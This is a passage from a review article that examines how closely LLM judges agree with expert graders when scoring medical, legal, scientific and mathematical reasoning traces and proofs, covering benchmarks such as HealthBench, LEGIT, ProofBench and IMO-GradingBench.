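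Both explanations are probably partly right, but neither fully accounts for MedGemma's 38.4% accuracy, which is low for a model whose traces contain three quarters of the steps leading to the answer. Part of the gap could come from how the final answers were extracted. Zhou and colleagues used fixed text patterns, and if these often missed MedGemma's wording, they would lower its measured accuracy but not its reasoning score. This is speculation, but anyone with the outputs could check it. It would also help to compare MedGemma and o3 only on questions that both answered correctly, as *MedGuideX* did with its two models.

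The gap between accuracy and reasoning isn't always this large. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) scored ten models on their diagnoses and on how closely their reasoning matched an expert panel's. The two scores differed by less than three points in all 3,033 combinations of case and model. These results aren't enough to support the study's conclusion that the models weren't just matching patterns. The models wrote the reasoning to justify their diagnoses, so a wrong diagnosis would usually come with reasoning that the panel didn't share.

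### How well do physicians agree with one another?

Several other medical studies do measure agreement between physicians, but they grade answers, not reasoning traces. The best known is OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), which uses GPT-4.1 to score chatbot replies in health conversations against criteria from physicians. To validate GPT-4.1's judgments, OpenAI had physicians decide whether replies met particular criteria and compared their decisions with the model's.

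*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 decisions by 186 physicians on whether a reply met a criterion. At least two physicians judged each pair of reply and criterion, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, with a macro-F1 of 0.709.

*MeditronFO* (2026) reran the test with a newer judge, Google's open model Gemma-4-31B, which did no better, scoring 0.698. Individual physicians averaged 0.672 when measured against their colleagues. These scores are probably close to the limit for this test, because a judge can't agree with two physicians when they disagree with each other.

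Borgohain and Mariathas examined why the physicians disagreed. Differences in how strict the physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their decisions, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the individual case. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad replies and split on the borderline ones. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of a disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Clearer test cases might therefore raise agreement somewhat, but missing context and ambiguity together explained only about 3% of the variation.

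The overall score can also hide whether a judge is too strict or too lenient, since physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. *MAM-AI* (2026) tested five judges on 6,853 of these items. GPT-5 marked criteria as met nearly 19 percentage points less often than the physicians did, while the largest open models did so more often. The study therefore reports agreement separately for criteria that physicians marked as met and as not met. The same split would be useful for MedThink-Bench.

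Finding an expert's step in a trace may be easier than applying HealthBench's criteria. When Borgohain and Mariathas had three models classify the criteria, about 70% were classified as normative, meaning that they call for an opinion on what a good reply should do. Many expert steps in MedThink-Bench instead state facts, such as the usual cause of a hospital infection. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians had a kappa of only 0.51 with each other. The kappa estimated above for GPT-4o-mini on MedThink-Bench is higher, at 0.62 to 0.71, but the comparison is loose because the material is so different.

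Zhao and colleagues' validation comes closer to checking steps, because their criteria follow the stages of clinical reasoning. Three physicians who hadn't helped write the criteria made 1,296 decisions about responses from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The automated judge had a macro-F1 of 0.930 against their majority vote. The physicians averaged 0.904 when each was compared with the other two and a fourth who settled disagreements. With criteria this specific, the judge agreed with the physicians, and the physicians with each other, far more than on HealthBench.

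Agreement still varied by stage. The judge's macro-F1 was 0.968 for calculations but 0.848 for applying evidence to the patient, with a kappa of 0.70. The physicians also had their lowest agreement at that stage, with kappas between 0.48 and 0.69. One overall figure would hide this variation, so *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends validating a medical judge separately on each criterion. A judge that is reliable on factual completeness may not be reliable on safety or the choice of treatment.

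### What happens without a list of expert steps?

Judges do much worse at noticing what is missing when they have to decide what should be there. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) had three models judge whether finished answers to patients' questions, rather than traces, left out anything important. They tested the judges on 540 answers in which clinicians had marked the omissions. Given one complete and one incomplete answer, the judges would have scored the complete one higher between 49% and 56% of the time, depending on the model and the prompt, where guessing gives 50%.

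Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they often identified different omissions. DeLucia and colleagues found that the two fully agreed on the omission in 24.6% of such cases, partly agreed in 45.2% and raised entirely different concerns in 30.2%. For one answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician said it needed a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge said it needed advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure.

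The percentages are approximate. GPT-5 Mini, which was also one of the judges, decided whether the reasons matched. For the larger of the two datasets, the verdicts came from GPT-4.1 applying the clinicians' criteria, not directly from clinicians. But an earlier study with direct expert labels, *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), found a similar weakness. Five open models matched the experts 97.6% of the time on whether an answer agreed with the scientific consensus, but only 68.2% on whether content was missing.

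These results make GPT-4o-mini's failure without the expert steps less surprising. The judge could apparently interpret a trace well enough, but without the expert list it lacked the steps the physicians expected to find there.

*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, November 2026) shows how much a judge's errors can matter even when its agreement figures look good. It compared six open models with clinicians as judges of German hospital documents. These were summaries of reports and nursing notes, discharge summaries and letters to cancer patients, so the audit doesn't test the grading of traces either. Most of the judging used general criteria such as accuracy and brevity, not a list of points for each case.

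For each type of task, Pakull and colleagues took a judge that matched the experts well and worked out what would change if it replaced them. These judges gave a different rating from the panel in 57.2% of decisions, picked a different winner in 41.7% of comparisons between two summaries, and missed 10.2% of the passages in which a clinician had found a major or critical error.

The first figure sounds worse than it is, because it counts a one-point difference on a five-point scale as a change. The usual agreement coefficients, which penalize small differences less than large ones, ranged from 0.62 to 0.87 for the same kind of rating. But averaging over many texts wouldn't remove the error, because the differences were systematic. The judge rated summaries as more succinct and more accurate than the clinicians did, and usually as less thorough. The figure for comparisons is imprecise because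 it comes from only 35 pairs of summaries, and the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between 27% and 58%.

The judge that found 90% of the serious errors also raised many false alarms. MedGemma-27B, which had the best reasoning score on MedThink-Bench, was the weakest at this task. With one of the prompts, it found only 13% of the errors.

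## Does the agreement hold in law and the sciences?

Key points in medicine are usually facts, such as the most common cause of a hospital infection, but in a lawsuit they are more often disputed questions. A trace can raise such a question but answer it wrongly. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, from December 2025, tests whether LLM judges can recognise when a trace raises the question and when it answers it wrongly. Its dataset, LEGIT, contains 24,406 judgments from Korean district courts.

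### From a court decision to a list of issues

The model under test receives the facts of a civil or administrative case and the plaintiff's claim, and must predict the court's order. The reference is a tree of issues drawn from the judgment, with the claim and order at the top and the arguments they depend on below.

In one case, the beneficiaries of an insurance policy sued the insurer after a death. The policy covered only accidents that were sudden, fortuitous and external, and the tree lists each of these requirements as a separate issue. Choking would count as an external cause, but an existing medical condition would not. The court dismissed the claim.

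The judge checks whether the trace covers each issue and reaches the right conclusion on it. OpenAI's o3 covered the cause of death but, relying on a paramedic's report, wrongly concluded that it was choking. EXAONE-3.5-7.8B, a small model from the Korean company LG, never listed the three conditions.

LEGIT includes only cases in which the law determines the court's order. It leaves out claims for pain and suffering, for example, because the court has discretion over the amount. A correct conclusion is therefore easier to define in LEGIT than in much of legal practice.

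### How closely did the judges match the lawyers?

Seven licensed Korean lawyers worked in two groups that could not confer. Both groups checked whether 44 traces covered a total of 300 issues and resolved them correctly, and ten LLM judges did the same. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.87 between the two groups of lawyers. It ranged from 0.62 to 0.74 between the lawyers and the commercial judges, which were all GPT-4.1 or Gemini models. Open models agreed less with the lawyers, with Gemma 3 12B reaching 0.53 and Gemma 3 4B reaching 0.20.

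An alpha of 0.87 is high for legal grading. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on grading open-ended legal answers, describes much larger disagreements. In a 1968 study, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide, and the reliability of a single professor's grades was 0.58. In a German mock exam, 15 or 16 people graded each script with a model solution but no point scheme. The highest and lowest grades for a script differed by an average of 6.5 points on an 18-point scale. LEGIT's lawyers had a much narrower task, which probably explains most of the difference.

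But LEGIT's coefficients are weaker evidence of agreement on key points than they seem, because they compare the traces' total scores, and half of each score depends on whether the trace predicted the right order. In a case with six issues below the top of the tree, a disagreement about whether the trace covers one of them can change the score by as little as a third of a point, while a disagreement about the order changes it by five points. This version of alpha squares the differences, so the disagreement about the order counts 225 times as much. A judge could therefore reach a respectable alpha while often misjudging coverage.

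In the labels for single issues, Gemini 2.0 Flash credited traces with more issues and more correct conclusions than the lawyers did, and rarely missed one that the lawyers had found. It tended to accept legal concepts that resembled those in the reference but were legally different.

The instructions should have had the opposite effect. The lawyers' guide set a loose standard for coverage. For instance, a trace could get credit for discussing whether a penalty was too harsh even if it didn't give the plaintiff's exact reasons. The LLM judges' prompt required very strict treatment of legal terms.

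LEGIT's LLM judges agreed more with one another when they scored issues separately than when they gave a single score from 0 to 10. No lawyers gave single scores, so the comparison doesn't show which method comes closer to experts. Judges that share a lenient bias will also agree with one another. The point scheme may also explain part of the difference, because awarding either 0 or 5 points for the order spreads the scores out, which tends to raise alpha.

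A court's judgment is also only one possible reference. According to Nagl, nobody has tested automatic legal graders on legally defensible solutions that differ from the reference, or on follow-on errors, which are conclusions that are wrong only because an earlier one was. In LEGIT, a trace loses points for both. A trace that gets a condition wrong will often get the issue above it wrong too, and perhaps the final order, so it can lose points several times for one mistake. German examination law forbids examiners to penalise the same error twice in this way.

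### Why did judges do worse on European Court cases?

*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, January 2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion about LLM judges in law, but the LLM judges in this study graded fragments of case facts rather than reasoning traces. A small language model predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, and two programs picked out the fragments to explain the prediction. Many fragments were unreadable, such as "000 . 8 . on 28" in a case about a flat in Moscow.

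A legal expert selected passages from the same ten cases. A second expert then assessed all 30 selections without seeing the rest of the case. For each selection, this expert decided whether the passages together supported a finding that the state had violated the applicant's rights, and whether they were enough to establish a violation. Three open models answered the same questions. The table shows their agreement with the second expert as kappa, with 95% intervals. In the columns marked "examples", the prompt also included the second expert's verdicts on four other cases.

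| Judge | Sufficient | Sufficient, examples | Supportive | Supportive, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.40 (0.05 to 0.71) | 0.30 (0.00 to 0.60) | 0.29 (−0.04 to 0.60) | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.35) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.22 (−0.07 to 0.53) | 0.20 (−0.14 to 0.55) | 0.03 (−0.18 to 0.29) | 0.13 (−0.13 to 0.41) |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.03 (−0.35 to 0.31) | 0.20 (−0.15 to 0.53) | −0.23 (−0.55 to 0.10) | 0.15 (−0.13 to 0.42) |

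Even the best result is only "fair" by the usual convention, which applies that label to a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4. But the intervals are too wide to rely on that label, since Llama's best result is compatible with anything from almost no agreement to quite good agreement. It is also unclear how well a second expert would have done. The closest figures come from a trial in which several experts judged whether single fragments supported the outcome. Their alpha was 0.73 for one program's fragments and 0.53 for the other's.

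A LEGIT judge receives a specific issue and the court's answer to it, and only has to look for them in the trace. The judges in the European study had to weigh the evidence themselves, using the text of the relevant human right and a general definition of "support" or "sufficient". Any guidance they had from the expert consisted of verdicts on other cases, not key points for the one they were judging. GPT-4o-mini also lacked key points from experts when it graded medical traces without the physicians' steps.

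The judges were also weaker. All three were open models from 2023 and 2024, while LEGIT's judges included commercial models from 2025. Because the two studies differed in the question, the guidance and the models, comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most.

### Can a judge match rubric items to steps?

Xie and colleagues use much smaller key points for mathematics. One of their problems gives x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4 and requires finding xy + 1/(xy). The rubric has items for multiplying the two equations to get 12, expanding the product to xy + 2 + 1/(xy), and concluding that the answer is 10. Another item covers a likely mistake, leaving out the 2.

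The judge was GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. It decided whether each item applied to the solution and which step the item referred to. Two of the authors made the same judgments for 664 items from 100 solutions. The judge and the authors agreed on 89.3% of the items, with a kappa of 0.76. These figures imply chance agreement of about 55%, so a single common label did not inflate the raw agreement much.

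When both named a step, they agreed on it 80.7% of the time. The solutions had numbered headings, which made agreement easier than it would be for most traces. The solutions were also short, averaging 3.6 steps on one set of competition problems, so some of the matches were probably luck.

Xie and colleagues don't report how often the two annotators agreed with each other, and the annotators weren't independent because they had worked on the method. The rubrics came from GPT-5, not from experts. The kappa of 0.76 therefore measures whether the judge and the two annotators applied the rubric items in the same way, not whether a mathematician would have chosen those items.

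In a separate check, Gemini 3 Flash accepted 98.0% of 51,583 items as valid, but the authors disagreed with it on 8 of the 100 items they reviewed. If those 100 were typical, Gemini would have rejected only about two of them, so the authors must have rejected at least six that it accepted. The true share of faulty items is therefore probably well above 2%.

### Did the explanation identify the real error?

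Sometimes the reference is a known error, and the judge has to decide whether an explanation identifies it. In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) took 32 short programs that simulate physical processes such as the spread of heat, and made a faulty version of each by, for example, flipping a sign. AI agents then had to say whether each program was physically valid. In one case the agent correctly rejected a faulty program but missed the flipped sign, and instead blamed the calculation of a shock wave's speed, which was correct.

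Berman and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro as a judge to measure how often an agent rejected a faulty program for the wrong reason. The judge received the correct program, the faulty one, a human-written note on the expected symptom and the agent's explanation. It classified the explanation as identifying none, some or all of the errors, and checked it for false claims about the code. Gemini 2.5 Flash often rejected faulty programs for the wrong reason. With reasoning switched on, 31% of its explanations missed every real error and 21% made a false claim. The newer Gemini 3.7 Flash always identified at least one real error.

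A human expert graded 20 of the 488 explanations without seeing the judge's labels. The expert and the judge agreed in 18 of the 20 cases (90%, with an interval of 70% to 97%) on whether the explanation identified none, some or all of the errors. They agreed in 19 cases on whether it identified at least one error, and in 18 on false claims. Kappas calculated from the published counts are 0.83 for identifying at least one error and 0.74 for false claims.

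However, half of the sample hardly tested the judge, because all ten explanations by Gemini 3.7 Flash identified a real error and contained no false claims. The expert and the judge agreed on every one. Among the ten by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge found false claims in six and the expert in four, which gives a kappa of 0.62. The judge was too strict here, whereas the LEGIT judge was too lenient.

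The reference was also unusually informative, because the judge could compare the two programs and see which lines differed. An expert's solution to a legal or medical problem doesn't show so precisely where a mistake is.

### When is agreement high?

In these four studies, agreement was fairly good when the judge had to look for something specific, such as a legal issue, a step of algebra or a known error in a program. It was poor when the judge had to decide for itself whether the evidence was sufficient.

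Some other results from science also show LLM judges agreeing with experts more on specific requirements than on broad questions. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared LLM judges with five experts. The judge had a kappa of 0.82 with the experts' combined labels on whether a submission met the rubric's requirements for validity, and pairs of experts had kappas between 0.82 and 0.91. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), even GPT-5, a strong judge, had a kappa of only 0.44 with experts on which of two research plans was better overall. The difference resembles the one in medicine between HealthBench's general criteria and the more specific ones of Zhao and colleagues.

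Small items don't guarantee agreement, though; they also have to make clear what counts as meeting them. *BLUEX v2* (2026) used 200 yes-or-no criteria to grade answers to Brazilian university entrance exams. Two human reviewers had a kappa of 0.82 with each other, but the judge's kappas with them were only 0.69 and 0.64, mostly because it was too lenient. In the study of research plans, the judges were too strict about individual criteria, probably because they and the experts treated partly met criteria differently.

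Some problems also have no single list of points to look for. *PhysElite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has its judges grade each step of a physics solution on its own merits instead of matching it to the reference.

The evidence that stronger judges agree more with experts is mixed. LEGIT gave ten judges the same items, and the weakest open models did far worse than the commercial ones. But among the commercial models, the smaller version was often stricter than the larger one and so agreed more closely with the lawyers. GPT-OSS-20B, also a small model, did well on algebra. A judge may only need to be good enough for the item it is judging, and telling two similar legal concepts apart takes more knowledge than recognising that a solution has multiplied two equations.

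Combining several judges may also help. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, cites a study in which pooling three models improved agreement with the experts' marks, raising quadratic weighted kappa by up to 0.15 over the best single model. This version of kappa penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

Averaging scores over traces also raises agreement. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests how well AI agents plan chemistry experiments. For predictive reasoning, one of the skills it measures, the judge's average scores for each model correlated at 0.86 and 0.92 with those of two researchers. In a smaller check by one author, the correlation for single traces was 0.68. GPT-4o-mini likewise ranked medical models more reliably than it scored single traces.

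These four studies can suggest that explicit key points and capable judges lead to high agreement, but they can't establish it. They use different measures on different kinds of text, and only LEGIT reports how well its experts agreed with each other on the same task as the judge. None varied how explicit the key points were and then compared the results with experts. Explicit points also make it easier for people to agree, so some of the apparent improvement may come from more consistent expert labels rather than better judging.

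LEGIT's seven lawyers could test whether separate key points help the judge by giving each of the 44 traces they graded a single score from 0 to 10, as the judges did. This should be quick, since their original grading took less than 13 hours in total. If, with these single scores, the judges' agreement with the lawyers fell by more than the lawyers' agreement with each other, that would be direct evidence that separate key points help.

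## Can a judge grade a mathematical proof against a reference solution?

Proofs are probably the hardest traces to grade against a reference. A proof problem may have no final answer to match. A valid proof may also share almost nothing with the expert's, which is why Lightman and colleagues withheld reference solutions from their labellers. And one gap can invalidate a proof that includes every other point in the reference.

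The 7-point marking scheme from Ma and colleagues, described earlier, is for a problem about the roots of a polynomial. The reference solution ends by proving the lemma that a polynomial with two consecutive zero coefficients can't have roots that are all real and different. For example, x³ + 1 has no x² or x term, and only one real root. The reference proves the lemma in two ways, using derivatives and counting sign changes among the coefficients. A judge should also give full marks for any other valid proof. A solution with a flawed proof of the lemma doesn't prove the theorem, and it can earn at most 5 points even if everything else is right.

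### Reference solution or marking scheme?

Ma and colleagues built the ProofBench dataset in October 2025 to compare ways of grading proofs. It has 145 problems from six competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates. Three models, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, each wrote a proof for every problem. Five people with experience of such competitions graded the 435 proofs from 0 to 7, using a marking scheme as a guide. 41% of the proofs had more than one grader, and the grades for those proofs were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

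Six models then graded the same proofs with the reference solution, with the marking scheme, with both, and with neither. The table gives the mean absolute error in points.

| Judge | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
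| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every judge much more than the reference solution did. A reference solution shows the steps but not how many points each is worth, so the judge still has to decide how many points to give an incomplete proof. The scheme also contains much of what is in the reference solutions, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote it from them.

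Adding the reference solution to the scheme helped only o3. The other five judges had slightly larger errors with both, although the intervals overlap. This may be because adding the solution raised all six judges' average grades, by 0.3 to 0.8 points. With the scheme alone, o3 had been 0.4 points too strict, so the increase brought it almost exactly into line with the experts, while most of the others were already too generous.

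Evaluators may still have reason to include the solution. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compared four prompts for grading university students' proofs with o3-mini, all of which included the grading rubric. The researchers used agreement with the human graders to choose among them, and picked the one that also included the instructor's solution.

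Without either aid, o3 had trouble judging how much progress a proof had made. It overrated proofs that the experts had scored from 0 to 2 by an average of 1.7 points. For proofs the experts had scored from 5 to 7, it gave 0.8 points less than it did with both aids. Being too generous to bad proofs and comparatively harsh on good ones is a serious fault in a judge that has to separate them.

The marking scheme may help partly because the experts graded with the same one. Ma and colleagues tested this by giving o3 a new scheme, written either by the same model or by a different one. In both cases, o3's grades moved further from the experts'. An evaluator whose scheme differs from the one the experts used should therefore expect larger errors than those in the table.

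The best instructions depended on the judge. o3 did best with the flexible instructions described earlier, which allow for a different valid proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini did better with the strict ones, probably because they gave too much credit otherwise. *QED-Nano* (2026), which trains a small model to write proofs, includes a grading prompt that handles unfamiliar approaches by ranking its criteria. Mathematical validity comes first, followed by the marking scheme, which is advisory. The reference solution comes last, as "an anchor for sufficiency, not exclusivity", meaning that it shows how complete a proof needs to be without prescribing the method.

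### How good was the best design?

The best design, ProofGrader, runs o3 five times with the reference solution, the marking scheme and the flexible instructions, and takes the median grade. Its grades are off by 0.926 points on average (the mean absolute error). A single run averages 0.981, so most of the improvement over a judge with no aids comes from the material rather than the repeated runs.

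ProofGrader came within one point of the expert grade for 77.7% of the proofs, not far below the 87.5% rate at which experts came within one point of each other. It was worse at ranking the three proofs of the same problem, with a Kendall's tau of 0.54. Ma and colleagues also inspected 50 proofs with large grading errors. ProofGrader had given some of them too many points because they followed the structure of the marking scheme, even though their central claim was false. It had penalized others twice for the same flaw.

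Another test measured whether ProofGrader could pick out good proofs. o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and experts graded all 464. For each problem, ProofGrader chose the proof it scored highest, and these proofs had an average expert grade of 4.14. Always choosing the proof that experts graded highest would give 4.62. Choosing with a judge that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect gave 2.48.

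ProofGrader thus closed 78% of the gap between the naive judge and the experts. Much of this comes from using a finer scale. If a binary judge labels five of the 16 proofs correct, or none, it can't choose among the tied proofs. A judge that gives points can rank a 5 above a 2 even if neither proof is complete. A finer scale wasn't enough by itself, though, because o3 also chose much worse proofs when it graded from 0 to 7 without either aid.

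### What does IMO-GradingBench test?

IMO-GradingBench, a larger collection from Google DeepMind, has 1,000 proofs that the company's internal models wrote for 30 hard olympiad-style problems. Experts graded each proof from 0 to 7. In the standard test, described in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, the judge gets neither the reference solution nor the grading guidelines. It has to sort each proof into one of four classes: correct (7 points), almost correct (4 to 6), partly correct (1 to 3) or incorrect (0).

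The classes are about equally common, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. In 2025 the most accurate judge was o3, at 54.0%. The version of Gemini Deep Think that had reached gold-medal level at the IMO was less accurate, at 50.2%, but its mistakes were smaller on average.

The same researchers report much better results for ProofAutoGrader, a judge based on Gemini 2.5 Pro that receives a reference solution and grading guidelines. Its scores correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on an easier set of problems and 0.93 on the harder set. These figures compare 14 models' average scores over 30 problems, not grades for individual proofs. Across 170 internal systems, the correlation was 0.87. The researchers recommend that people still check individual grades, partly because the judge sometimes penalised unusual but correct proofs.

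*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested judges on single proofs, giving them the reference solution but not the marking scheme. It counted a grade of 6 or 7 as a pass and compared the judges' pass-or-fail decisions with those of experts on 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench. Failing every proof would give 71.5% agreement. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the experts on 85.5% of the proofs, with a kappa of 0.68, and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 84.0%. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that costs about a hundredth as much as Claude, agreed on 87.5%, though its average over four runs was 85.1%.

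Without a reference, small models do worse than the strongest ones. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of sound proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. It ranged from 76.6% for a small Qwen model to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grayzel suggests that the gap closed in the other experiment because the reference left the judge with less to work out. This fits the finance results of Krumdick and colleagues, where a small judge with human references beat GPT-4o without them. But the two proof studies used different prompts, mostly different models and different pass marks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

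Even with a reference, a judge can accept a proof that experts failed. Grayzel also tried a rule that accepts a proof only if three inexpensive judges all accept it. Across all 1,000 proofs, the experts had failed about one in seven of the proofs the rule accepted, and the rule rejected 22% of the proofs the experts had passed.

### Does it help to ask for a comparison?

A judge given a reference solution may still make little use of it. *Rethinking LLM Judges* (2026) tested grading strategies on IMO-GradingBench and on solutions to Putnam problems. One strategy, comparative prompting, uses a single prompt to ask the judge to compare the student's solution explicitly with the reference. It ranked among the top three strategies for correlation with human grades for all five models tested, and first for three of them.

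Three more elaborate methods did consistently worse than the simpler ones. In G-Eval, the model first writes out its own evaluation steps. In Chain-of-Verification, it drafts a judgment, then checks the draft by answering its own questions about it. In Debate, several copies of a model argue before a verdict. Dev and colleagues at RAND similarly found that the simplest design was usually best or close to it.

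Letting the judge reason freely before grading often made its grades less consistent and did not significantly change how well they matched the human grades. Giving the reasoning a fixed structure restored consistency and often improved the match, most clearly for models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1.

Naik and colleagues found that judges repeated their own verdicts more reliably when set to a higher reasoning effort. This seems to conflict with the result for free reasoning, but that result came from varying what the prompt asked the judge to write, whereas Naik and colleagues varied how long a model trained to reason could think. An evaluator can reasonably use a high reasoning setting and still give the judge a fixed procedure.

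Overly strict grading instructions can make a judge less accurate. When Naik and colleagues used a prompt that required step-by-step checking, their judges rejected many sound proofs, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy dropped by 27.3%. They suggest that the judges missed places where a proof's overall structure resolved an apparent local problem. Sun's stricter checker also rejected valid research proofs.

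*Mixture of Graders*, a follow-up with 13 strategies, found that comparative prompting was the strongest default, but that some other strategy would have been better on 76% of the problems. That figure is probably too high, because the grades are noisy and one of the other 12 strategies will often be closer to the human grade by chance. But some of the advantage was predictable. A small model that chose a strategy after reading the problem and the reference reduced the mean squared error by up to 27.8% compared with the best fixed strategy.

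### Which judges were too generous on university proofs?

Olympiad problems need little specialised knowledge and have detailed marking schemes. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) instead tested judges on 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses, in ten subjects from differential equations to graph theory. Five models wrote proofs, and 48 experts with doctoral-level training spent more than 1,000 hours grading them from 0 to 1. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9, which meant it was logically complete with at most minor flaws in presentation.

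Seven models then graded the same proofs using problem-specific rubrics that GPT-5.2 Pro had drafted and the experts had revised. The table compares three of these judges with the experts, who passed 67.7% of the proofs. The kappas are approximations calculated from the published rates.

| Judge | Share of all proofs passed | Share of flawed proofs passed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 0.28 |
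| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 0.50 |

DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate was the closest to the experts', but only because its errors partly cancelled out. It passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts failed, and it failed 12.3% of the proofs that they passed.

How generous the judges were depended on the subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's average score was 0.36 higher than the experts', and Qwen 2.5 Max's was 0.30 higher. In the subjects where they were most generous, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.20 too high and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.18 too high. On a scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.36 is enough to make a seriously flawed proof look nearly complete.

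In complex analysis, some judges graded more harshly than the experts: Grok 4's scores were 0.15 lower and DeepSeek-V3's were 0.14 lower. Gonzalez and colleagues think the experts accepted standard calculations without every routine step written out, while the judges required those steps. Subtracting a fixed amount, such as 0.1, from all of a judge's scores would move these scores further from the experts'.

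Gonzalez and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 Pro a second rubric, which penalised the use of advanced theorems that a student on the course wouldn't be allowed to assume. The model's correlation with the experts hardly changed, from 0.69 to 0.67. They conclude that more detailed rubrics do little to improve a judge. The experiment can't really show this, because the experts had graded only by the first rubric, so a judge that followed the second one perfectly would have agreed less with their grades. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with ProofBench, where a marking scheme reduced every judge's error considerably.

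### Where does proof grading stand in late 2026?

In the hardest recent test, *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues made 48 proofs by planting errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each error matched a deduction in the marking scheme. Two experts graded the proofs, and their grades agreed with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76.

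Every judge scored below 0.70 when given the reference solution and the marking scheme. Ospanov and colleagues treat 0.70 as the minimum for automatic scoring. The best judge reached 0.53 when given neither. Results varied widely between recent models. With ProofGrader's prompt and a majority vote over 16 runs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.66, Gemini 3 Pro 0.46 and Kimi K2.5 0.27. Gemini's grades were 1.3 points too high on average.

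These proofs are difficult for a judge that compares texts, because a faulty proof made by altering the reference solution still looks very much like it. The test doesn't cover the opposite hard case, a valid proof that looks nothing like the reference. It also has only six problems, so the exact figures could change a good deal on another competition.

Ospanov and colleagues improved some of the judges by having them defend every possible grade. The model writes a justification for each grade from 0 to 7. The same model then rates, in repeated rounds, how fair a justification is. In round t, the program chooses the grade g with the highest value of

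average rating of g so far + c × √(2 ln t / n),

where n is the number of times it has already examined g, and c is a constant. The first term favours grades that have done well, and the second favours grades that the program has examined less often. With 16 rounds, this raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa from 0.46 to 0.63, but left DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 0.66.

LLM judges have a persistent weakness in assigning partial credit. *RefGrader* (2025) reported that models could reliably flag incorrect proofs but were poor at deciding how many points an incomplete one deserved. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) groups reference solutions by approach, as *RefGrader* does, and uses a separate rubric for each group. Its results show that judges have improved. On 90 proofs with human grades, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched those grades more closely than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave partial credit for work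 that 3.1 Pro scored at zero and gave full marks less readily.

A good judge with a reference can sort olympiad proofs into passes and fails with about 85% agreement, which is useful for comparing models or filtering large numbers of proofs. It is less dependable at awarding points, and neither result covers research mathematics, where expert review is still the standard. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, in Scientific American, describes a test of AI systems on research-level problems. The organisers paid experts to review the proofs over two days at Harvard.

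### When is a judge unnecessary?

An evaluator can avoid judging proofs by asking for something easier to check. MathArena, a platform that compares models on mathematics, has retired its competition problems because models became too good at them, and now uses recent research papers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes MathArena's three current tests, none of which requires grading a proof written in ordinary language.

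In one test, the model gives a final answer, and the test's LLM judge agreed with the correct label on 99.65% of earlier responses. In another, the model is told to try to prove a statement that is known to be false. The judge only has to decide whether the response claims a proof, since any such proof must be wrong. In the third, the model has to write a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics.

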